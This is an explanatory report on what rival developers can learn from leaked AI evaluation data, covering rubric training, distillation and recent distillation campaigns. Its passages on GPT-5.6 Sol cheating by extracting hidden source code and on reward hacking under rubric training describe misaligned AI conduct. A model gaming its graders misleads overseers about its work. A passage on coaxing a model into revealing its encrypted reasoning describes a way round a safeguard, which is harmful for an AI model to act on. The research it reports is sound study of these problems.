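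A bigger difficulty is that an unreleased model may be stronger than every model the rival used to fit the formula. The *tinyBenchmarks* method worked well on models newer than those it was fitted to, but the paper's limitations section warns of errors if capabilities jump. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this harder case by fitting several methods to the weaker half, or the weakest 70%, of a set of models and applying them to the strongest 30%. All but one of the sophisticated methods did worse than taking the average score on a random sample of questions. The *tinyBenchmarks* method did better than most, but still worse than the random sample. The plain paired comparison is therefore safer for a new frontier model, because it shows how the two models did on these questions and doesn't depend on the new model resembling older ones.

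A rival with only a few of a model's overall scores could still guess at others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and its predictions are more accurate when another benchmark closely tracks the missing one. But the error varied about 40-fold across the 84 models, and a rival wouldn't know in advance whether an unreleased model was one of the predictable ones.

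### What can make the estimate wrong

All these calculations assume that the questions were drawn at random from a much larger pool, as Miller states explicitly. But contractors may have kept a prompt because a model failed it. If the file in the worked example contained only the 120 questions that the unreleased model got wrong, the known model would be right on 28 of them. It would then appear to lead by 23% to 0%, even though it is the weaker model.

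A subtler error arises when contractors kept only the prompts that an earlier version failed. Suppose, as Miller does in an example, that a model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model fails half the questions on its first attempt. Most of those are hard for it, but on some it was unlucky, and if it tries the failed ones again it will get a third of them right. A rival who saw the old version at 0% and the new one at 33% might conclude that the developer had made great progress, when the two could be the same model. The rival can't correct for this unless the file records how the prompts were chosen.

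The rival may also misidentify the model that produced the leaked responses. METR, an organisation that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, received both the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. A file named after the model could contain results from either. It is also uncertain which model produced the Apple outputs in the Mercor samples.

After the model is released, the rival can check the leaked responses by giving the same prompts to the public model and measuring how often the answers match. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use this kind of matching to test whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt, they first measured how often the same model's answers differ between runs. The check comes too late to help anyone estimate the model's strength before its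 release, but the rival would learn whether to trust the next leak from the same source.

Another of their methods looks for improbable patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones. To test it, they told models to be extremely cautious on some questions and not on others. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of these cases. A rival could try the method on a leaked file to see whether someone had doctored it or mixed responses from two models, although the researchers didn't test it for that.

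Scores also depend on the test settings. *Meta's Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which describes how Meta tested its Muse Spark models, shows how much these settings vary within one company. On most tests each model had one attempt per problem, but on the visual puzzle test ZeroBench a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 40% chance on each independent attempt would score 40% under the first rule and 92% under the second. Meta ran its models at the highest reasoning effort, and on one test it reported results with and without tools. It also repaired faulty tests for five of the 500 programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which alone could change a score by one percentage point.

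If the log's header leaks too, the rival can run its own model under the settings it lists, which removes most of this difficulty. A rival with only the responses can still look in them for signs of the settings, such as calls to a search tool.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a scoring rule can matter. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when METR counted it as success. METR didn't regard either number as a robust measurement. A rival with only a leaked total could misjudge the time horizon by a factor of more than twenty, but with the full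 transcripts it could find the cheating and apply its own rule.

### Unnamed models on public sites

Developers sometimes deliberately let outsiders try an unreleased model. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, a visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes, using the same kind of statistical model that Mercor used for job applicants. In spring 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o there under a joke name before announcing it, and users noticed that it was unusually good.

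For a rival, querying an unreleased model through a site that compares models is in some ways better than a leak. The rival can write its own prompts, including ones it guesses are near the limit of the model's ability. But it can't choose which model will answer. If the site picked two models at random from a list of 50, only 4% of conversations would include the one the rival cared about, so collecting 400 responses would take about 10,000 conversations. The rival would also have to guess who made the model and what settings it was running with.

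The developer keeps much more control than it would after a theft, because it chooses which version to show and when, and it can withdraw the model. This control can also lead people to misjudge the model. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Anyone who had used the site to judge the coming release would have overestimated it, so mistaking one version for another can cause errors even without a leak.

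Developers' use of these sites suggests that they don't consider a model's rough strength much of a secret in its last weeks before release, or that they value the feedback more than the secrecy. They might still worry about a leak of a complete log, because it could show a rival every subject in which the model is weak, while a visitor to the site sees only scattered answers to their own and other people's questions.

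### How long the knowledge stays valuable

Knowing how strong a model will be is an advantage only until its release, when anybody can test it. Recent releases have come quickly. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached its score around 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 a higher one around 1 September, 84 days later. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 was in the lead. At that pace, a developer tests a new model for at most a few months before the public gets it, and a thief needs part of that time to steal the data, find a buyer and hand it over.

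The newest dated rubrics in the Mercor samples, for example, were two months old when the theft became public. If the responses are about as old, even the newest were ten months old by December 2026, long enough for more than three releases at Anthropic's recent pace.

With a few weeks' warning, a rival can bring forward its own release, change its prices or choose which results to advertise, but it can't train a much better model. Evidence of which skills the unreleased model's developer is improving may stay useful for longer, since it could also influence the rival's next model.

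What happens after a model's release depends on how quickly others catch up. Raschka measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match the best closed models on an index of benchmark scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights did on 1 December. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days only because no other open-weight model had overtaken it. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

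These lags are a guide to how long it stays valuable to know how to build such a model, because that knowledge keeps its value until competitors can build one themselves. A leaked method in cybersecurity might stay valuable for longer than one in a field where open models are closer behind. The lags don't measure how fast a leaked score goes stale, because the score becomes public at release whether or not anyone has caught up. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lags are longer.

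People outside the industry can also profit from advance knowledge by betting on it. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so they may have had nothing to do with test results. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out two days before the deadline. The winners could have had inside information or been lucky, but either way they were betting on the release date, not on how good the model was.

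Some betting markets pay out on model ability. One is on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the company in first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard wins. Leaked results on private prompts would be an imperfect guide to that ranking, because it depends on visitors' votes for the answers they like, and a rubric may reward something else. Fortune (2026) reported that the betting site Polymarket explicitly banned trading on stolen confidential information in late March 2026. No public evidence connects a bet to leaked evaluation data. But somebody with leaked scores could bet without a model or computing power, so rival developers aren't the only people who might pay for the scores.

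## What a rival gains from leaked rubrics

A leaked rubric can stay useful longer than a leaked score, because a rival can train its own models with it. It may also show what another developer wants from a model and which faults the developer is trying to remove. But a rival can write its own rubrics, download public ones or have a model generate them, so a leaked set is only worth having if it is better than those.

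### Inside a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench is public, so anyone can see what expert rubrics look like. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, and it has 48,562 criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. As in the warfarin rubric, points can be positive or negative. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives an example with ten criteria, an emergency physician's question about new guidelines for cardiac arrest. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many.

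*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, Mercor's test of work in banking, consulting, law and medicine. Each case has about 15 pass-or-fail criteria, all with equal weight. One published case concerns an investment firm that may buy a wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The first criterion requires the response to put the investors' net annual return at 29.79%, and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. Because a rubric like that contains the answers, somebody who stole it could train a model on that problem, but would learn little about how to grade another.

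*The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), another Mercor test, adds hurdle criteria. A response that fails a hurdle scores zero overall. In one example, the user wants two gaming laptops on a budget of $800. The price is the hurdle, and the other eight criteria, such as memory and graphics card, only count if the laptops fit the budget. For shopping and gaming questions, a response also loses a point if it appears to meet a criterion but its web source doesn't support the claim.

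In Mercor's test for agents, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that on this test OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met an average of 38.7% of the criteria per task but passed only 23.0% of tasks. A rival that wanted to reproduce another company's scores would therefore need both the criteria and the rule for combining the verdicts on them.

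Suppose a user asks whether melatonin helps with jet lag. A hypothetical rubric might give 5 points for saying that it probably does, 3 for explaining when to take it and 2 for citing a trial, and deduct 4 for a claim that the cited source doesn't support. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise medical evidence, also deducts 4 points for citing an irrelevant source as support, and deducts 6 for inventing a source.

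The score is the total points divided by 10, the most a response can earn. A sound answer that meets the first two criteria and cites nothing gets 8/10, or 0.8. Another answer written to fit the rubric adds a citation to a trial that did not find what the answer claims. It gets 10/10, or 1.0, if the grader misses the error, and 6/10, or 0.6, if the grader catches it.

If the grader catches the bad citation with probability *q*, the second answer averages 1.0 − 0.4*q*, which beats the first answer's 0.8 whenever *q* is below one half. Doubling the penalty to 8 points would lower that threshold to one quarter. So the rubric can encourage made-up support unless the grader checks carefully.

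### How a rubric trains a model

Gunjal and colleagues use such scores to train a model, in a method they call Rubrics as Rewards. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, at temperature 1 so that they differ. A grader model scores each response against that prompt's rubric. The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model so that the tokens in above-average responses become slightly more likely and those in below-average responses slightly less likely. The model never receives the rubric, which affects training only through the scores.

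A common version of the algorithm divides each response's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The best response then counts for +1.4, the worst for −1.4 and the middle two for 0.

A model learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses get the same score, which is why partial credit helps. On APEX-Agents, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking failed all eight of its attempts on more than 85% of the tasks. With all-or-nothing scoring, it would have learned nothing from those tasks. But it met 11.5% of the criteria on average, and Vidgen and colleagues note that this percentage can be the more informative measure for training. A rival whose model is much weaker than the one the rubrics were meant for might find many of the prompts too hard to be useful.

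In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt. The simplest baseline used the same training, but its grader rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method beat that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains, so the differences in points are smaller.

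Rubrics written for individual prompts worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise. A leaked general style guide would therefore probably be less useful for training than a leaked set of prompts with their own rubrics. The weights given to the criteria hardly mattered. In one comparison, the model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without the labels that marked some criteria as more important, and 37.2% with them. In the method that did best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. A rival that obtained only the text of the criteria, without the weights, could still use them for training.

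### Higher scores and worse answers

Training rewards a higher score, whether or not the answers have improved. A model can therefore over-optimise, getting better at satisfying the rubric without getting better at the task. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this by training the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria that the trained model had just started to get credit for.

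With the weak grader, much of that credit was undeserved. On medical prompts, all three frontier models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or crediting a claim the response only implied. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain.

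A strong grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics left things out. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% checked that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

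*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline in answer quality after rubric training to scoring by adding up points. After training on medical rubrics, a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

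To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more specific item, without analyzing it, added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. They then grouped related criteria so that a group counted only if the response met all of them, and added conditions that could cancel a group, such as delaying urgent care. With these changes, the consensus score after training was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and the ordinary score was also higher. ACE's hurdles work similarly.

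Rubric training can still improve a model. In the same study, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers in writing and dialogue, and ordinary rubric training raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. The medical results come from model-written rubrics. Physicians' rubrics may be harder to exploit, since HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on correctness and on things to avoid.

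A rival that trained on stolen rubrics could still end up with a model that does well on those rubrics and badly with users. To detect this, it would need a separate check on the model's responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, scores the same responses with both the training grader and a stronger model from another company, and treats a growing gap between the two scores as a warning. Its proposed remedy, as *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises it, is to leave out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. A rival could find that idea in the published papers, but couldn't tell from the rubrics whether the original developer used it.

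### What a rubric discloses without any training

A rival can also learn from rubrics without training on them. A large collection sorted by subject suggests where a developer is spending money, because good rubrics are expensive. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, bankers spent thousands of hours writing and refining more than 100 criteria per task. A company that commissions that much work in a field presumably has plans there. Mercor already advertises tests in law, medicine and banking, so the broad fields are mostly known. A rival would learn more from the amount of work in each field and any recent move into a new one. It would learn nothing about any client's plans from rubrics for Mercor's own benchmarks.

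A rubric's point values show how a developer weighs one fault against another. *EvidenceAgentBench* takes off 3 points for recommending a treatment to a specific patient and 2 for refusing a harmless question about evidence. Its author evidently considers recklessness slightly worse than excessive caution. A rival could learn similar things about a commercial model after its release by asking it a few hundred borderline questions. The rubric would also show what the developer was aiming for where the model falls short.

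A rubric's penalties may reveal the faults that a developer is trying to correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that developers now penalise longer answers on HealthBench, which suggests that models had started to pad them. But a penalty doesn't show how often a model commits the fault, because its writer may have added it as a precaution. On ACE, which applied the same check for unsupported claims to ten models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.0% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 passed 70.8% of the time. A rival with only the rubrics couldn't have told which of the two had the bigger problem.

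### Whether rubrics are the main prize

Kannegieter raised the concern that the Mercor theft had exposed how developers manage the making of their products, and predicted that companies close behind the leaders, especially in China, would try to get the data. There is some experimental support for the idea that rubrics are more valuable than the answers stored next to them. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model in several ways on the HealthBench prompts they had set aside for training, and tested it on the 1,000 they had held back:

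| What the training used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, which the model imitated | 20.4% |
| Grader's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics led to a much better score than imitating expert answers did. But a rival with only the reference answers could show them to a grader, which gave about 70% of the improvement that the physicians' rubrics gave over an unaided grader. Stolen rubrics are even less valuable if the rival has a model write its own from the reference answers, because those rubrics worked as well as the physicians' (last row). The 1.1-point difference between the two is too small to mean much.

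An AI developer that buys stolen rubrics can often get whatever else it needs to train a model with them. Rubrics for individual prompts are useless without the prompts, but a vendor usually stores the two together. Training with rubrics also requires a good grader, but anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 92% of criteria in tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues used only one machine with eight graphics processors to train their 7-billion-parameter model. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power, but a company that builds such models already has it.

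A more serious objection is that much good material is already public. Besides HealthBench, a rival can download the roughly 40,000 prompts with rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues released. Mercor published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks, with their rubrics and model answers, in January 2026, two months before the theft. It kept 400 cases secret for each of its other two tests, but released 100 examples from APEX and 80 from ACE, along with the grading method. A rival that wanted to know how Mercor uses hurdles or penalises unsupported claims could read about it for free. It couldn't get the secret cases this way, or whatever Mercor's clients commissioned for themselves.

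### Expert rubrics against model-written ones

Stolen expert rubrics are worth little if models can write equally good ones. The table suggests that they can, at least for ordinary medical questions with reference answers. In other experiments, model-written rubrics did less well.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already picked the better one. It used difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The models picked the better response 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, where guessing would give 50%, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written rubrics. Generating more rubrics, or revising them repeatedly, didn't close the gap.

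In one case a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to point out that information is missing. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3%. The gap was widest on safety questions, where one model went from 25% with its own rubrics to 91% with human ones. Human rubrics state when a response should refuse, which model-written rubrics often omit.

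Newer methods have made only modest progress on this test. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write several rubrics for each prompt, keep the one that best separated a strong model's responses from a weak one's, and then add missing criteria and remove misleading ones. This gave about 60% accuracy on the *RubricBench* pairs, even counting only those where the rubric showed a clear difference.

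They also ranked eight models' responses with both their own rubrics and expert ones. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is better than it sounds, because experts don't fully agree with each other either. The committees of bankers behind *BankerToolBench* struggled to reach a consensus, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly.

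Despite the low correlation, training a small model on the rubrics improved its HealthBench score by about 20%, as judged by the physicians' criteria. This is probably because training only requires the rubric to pick out the better of one model's own attempts more often than not, rather than to rank eight fairly good models perfectly. Tkachenko and colleagues didn't train a model on the physicians' rubrics for comparison, so their result doesn't show how much a stolen set would have added.

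The comparison by Gunjal and colleagues tests training directly, but it used a small model from 2024 and covered a single field. *RubricBench* covers more fields and includes deliberately hard cases, but it tests judging, and its models had to write rubrics from the instruction alone. Together, they suggest that stolen expert rubrics help little with routine questions that have known answers, and more where the right response is to refuse, ask for clarification or admit that a task is impossible. The rubric-writing models in these studies are all well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the advantage of human rubrics may have shrunk.

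Some of what models miss when they write rubrics may be the preferences of the people the rubric is for, rather than expertise. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compared human and model-written rubrics for marking students' short answers. In one dataset, the human rubric was about how many scientific questions a student had raised, while the model's was about depth of understanding. Automatic marking was not consistently as accurate with the model's rubrics as with the human ones. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't know what the teachers intended may write criteria that miss what mattered to them. The unusual criteria in a stolen rubric could therefore be hard-won knowledge or just the preferences of a competitor's clients or managers, which the rival doesn't necessarily share.

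Stolen rubrics could also help a rival write new ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that a model wrote more human-like rubrics when given human rubrics for similar questions, and that this worked better than training the model to write them. A large stolen collection would supply examples in fields where few are public. However, the study measured how closely the results resembled human rubrics, and more human-like rubrics may not train better models.

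A stolen set of rubrics may also become outdated within a single training run. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training in which the criteria change as the model makes new mistakes. The dated copies in the Mercor files might let a buyer follow some of the revisions, but each revision may respond to the faults of one particular model. A rival's model will have different faults, and the rival would have to run its own tests and pay its own experts to find them.

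## What a rival gains from leaked responses

A rival that obtains responses from another developer's model (the teacher) can use them for distillation, training its own model (the student) to imitate them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that some, including OpenAI, offer tools that let business customers do the same. Anyone with an account can collect a released model's responses, so a leak matters most if it contains something a customer couldn't get.

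### How distillation works

Suppose a rival obtains 20,000 prompts with one response each. It first throws out whatever the student model shouldn't copy, such as wrong answers, refusals and near-duplicates. If the grader's scores leaked too, the rival can simply keep the responses that scored well. Suppose 12,000 responses remain after this filtering.

The rival then trains the student to predict each response one token at a time. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, which for one response is

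−Σ log *p*(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual next token, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the response. If *p* is 20% for some token, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 60%, it adds only 0.51. After a few passes through the 12,000 responses, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, often even for prompts that weren't in the file.

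This procedure doesn't check whether responses are true, so the student copies mistakes and pet phrases along with skills. Unlike a model trained with a rubric, the student never makes its own attempts, so it can't discover an answer better than the teacher's. A developer can distil first and then use reinforcement learning.

CNAS points out that a developer who queries a teacher model can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. A rival with a leaked file is limited to the prompts that the test's designers chose.

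### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Many models reason in writing before they answer, often at much greater length than the answer. If the task is to fix a bug, the final response may be a single changed line, and a student model can learn little from that about fixing other bugs. The reasoning shows which explanation the model tried first, which test ruled it out and where it looked next. A student that learns to imitate the reasoning can use the same approach on a different program.

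Developers usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls the full reasoning a prime target for people trying to copy a model.

In November 2026 OpenAI published an experiment on how much the full version adds, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A teacher of about GPT-6 Astra's ability worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on the summaries that customers see and another copy on the full reasoning, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the scores on two security tests:

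| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student that saw the full reasoning did clearly better, but the student that saw only summaries still reached 73% of that student's final score on one test and 80% on the other. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to slow copying but not prevent it.

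The scores in the table come from runs in which the students could reason for up to about 520,000 tokens, by OpenAI's weighted count. When the limit was about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with 18.0% against 13.6%. The other student may have learned to reason for longer than that limit allowed. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, so it has an interest in showing that hiding it is worthwhile. It plans further tests with other students and training methods.

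### What graded pairs add

The samples from the Mercor breach included pairs of responses with a judgment of which was better. In a hypothetical pair of answers to the warfarin question, both urge the user to take his father to urgent care today, but one also suggests skipping tonight's dose. A physician prefers the answer without that suggestion. A student model trained only to imitate the better answer would not learn what was wrong with the other one.

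To learn from such judgments, developers commonly assume that every response has a reward, *r*, and that the chance of an expert preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the gap is 1.1, the expert prefers A 75% of the time. If the gap is 0, the expert is equally likely to prefer either response. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each strength written as exp(*r*). Since exp(1.1) is about 3, a gap of 1.1 means that A's strength is about three times the other response's. Mercor used this model to rank job applicants.

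Nobody knows the rewards in advance, so the developer trains a model to estimate them. The developer starts with a language model and changes its last layer to output one number instead of probabilities for the next token. For each pair, the training algorithm uses the formula to compute the probability of the expert's choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability.

Suppose the model at first rates the answer about skipping a dose 0.5 higher than the answer the physician chose. The formula then gives the physician's choice a probability of 38%. The strength of the correction is one minus that probability, or 0.62. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with a gap of 1.1 gets a correction of 0.25, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

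Training on thousands of pairs gives the developer a reward model, which can score responses that no expert has read. A rival could train one on leaked pairs and use it in reinforcement learning, much as it would use a rubric. It could also skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the student directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

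A reward model trained on leaked pairs can capture preferences that nobody wrote down, such as how bluntly to correct a user. But it learns the preferences of the people who judged the pairs, which may only roughly match the developer's. If those people tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model will also score longer answers higher. The pairs also show another model's mistakes, so the scores may be unreliable when the rival's model makes different mistakes.

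### How much data is enough

A thousand examples can change a model a great deal. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model, and selected 1,000 that were well-formed, difficult and varied. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 8 correct answers to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, and training on 1,000 picked at random gave 11.

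The choice of examples therefore mattered more than the number, though with 30 problems a difference of one or two could easily be luck. A leaked set is unlikely to be as well chosen for teaching, but it might still be better than a random one, because test writers also want difficult and varied questions.

A small set seems to be enough when the student already has most of the necessary knowledge. Qwen2.5 had learned a lot of mathematics in earlier training, and the thousand examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering. Ye and colleagues, in *LIMO* (2025), got a similar result with about 800 examples. Those examples helped Qwen2.5 far more than they helped an older Qwen model of the same size.

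Small sets also have limits. Muennighoff and colleagues presented a simple way to make a model more accurate, which was to let it reason for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared models with and without training on distilled reasoning, and found that this training did not significantly affect how accuracy changed with reasoning length. Larger sets can give better results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own reasoning model, and the trained model scored about 73% on the AIME problems. The teacher model was also different, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

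A leading developer can't repeat the large gain that the *s1* model made, because the developer's models already reason at length. A thousand leaked responses would probably help it most with a narrow skill that its model has nearly mastered. Raising a model's general ability would take many more responses, and the easiest way to get those is to query the teacher model.

### What rivals already collect without a leak

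Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later disclosures gave larger numbers:

| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
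| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million |

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the June figure, which covers April to June and may be part of the September figure. The larger number for Alibaba comes from a news summary, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which adds that the campaign targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

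DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it went beyond collecting answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished responses and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them and write it out step by step. Reasoning produced this way may be useful for training, but it isn't necessarily the reasoning that led to the response, which a developer's own log can contain.

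The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes an even simpler method. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and displayed the responses as if they came from its own Kimi model. In ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account, which is few enough to look like ordinary use. At that rate, a rival could collect the 20,000 responses of the invented leak in 16 hours.

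Some rivals also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, according to ClawBeat. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying. Bought transcripts resemble leaked responses in that the buyer doesn't choose the prompts, but they come from publicly available models and don't include an expert's grades.

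In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the allegations against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but Tian may have one too, since his former employer was among the companies Anthropic accused in September. His point that distillation is common also doesn't answer the charge that the accused companies used fraudulent accounts.

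The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the accusations in a joint advisory in September, writing that distillation was the core of six companies' development strategy. The advisory has at least one flaw, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, months before either of them. At most, those two models could have helped with later versions.

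The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's contribution to China's AI sector as a whole. The disclosures do show that responses from released models are available in quantities that few evaluation leaks could match.

### Defences that a leak gets around

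Developers now try to stop customers from extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes operators who did this without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI's software gives customers the reasoning in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue later. According to 日本時事新聞, the operators moved the encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and got the model to write it out in readable form. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI concluded that people connected to Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign.

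OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with the company's next models, describes safeguards against distillation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the card's statement that OpenAI strengthened these safeguards. GPT-6.2 ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and OpenAI's software discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning, and separate classifiers check its answers and anything it sends to outside tools for leaks.

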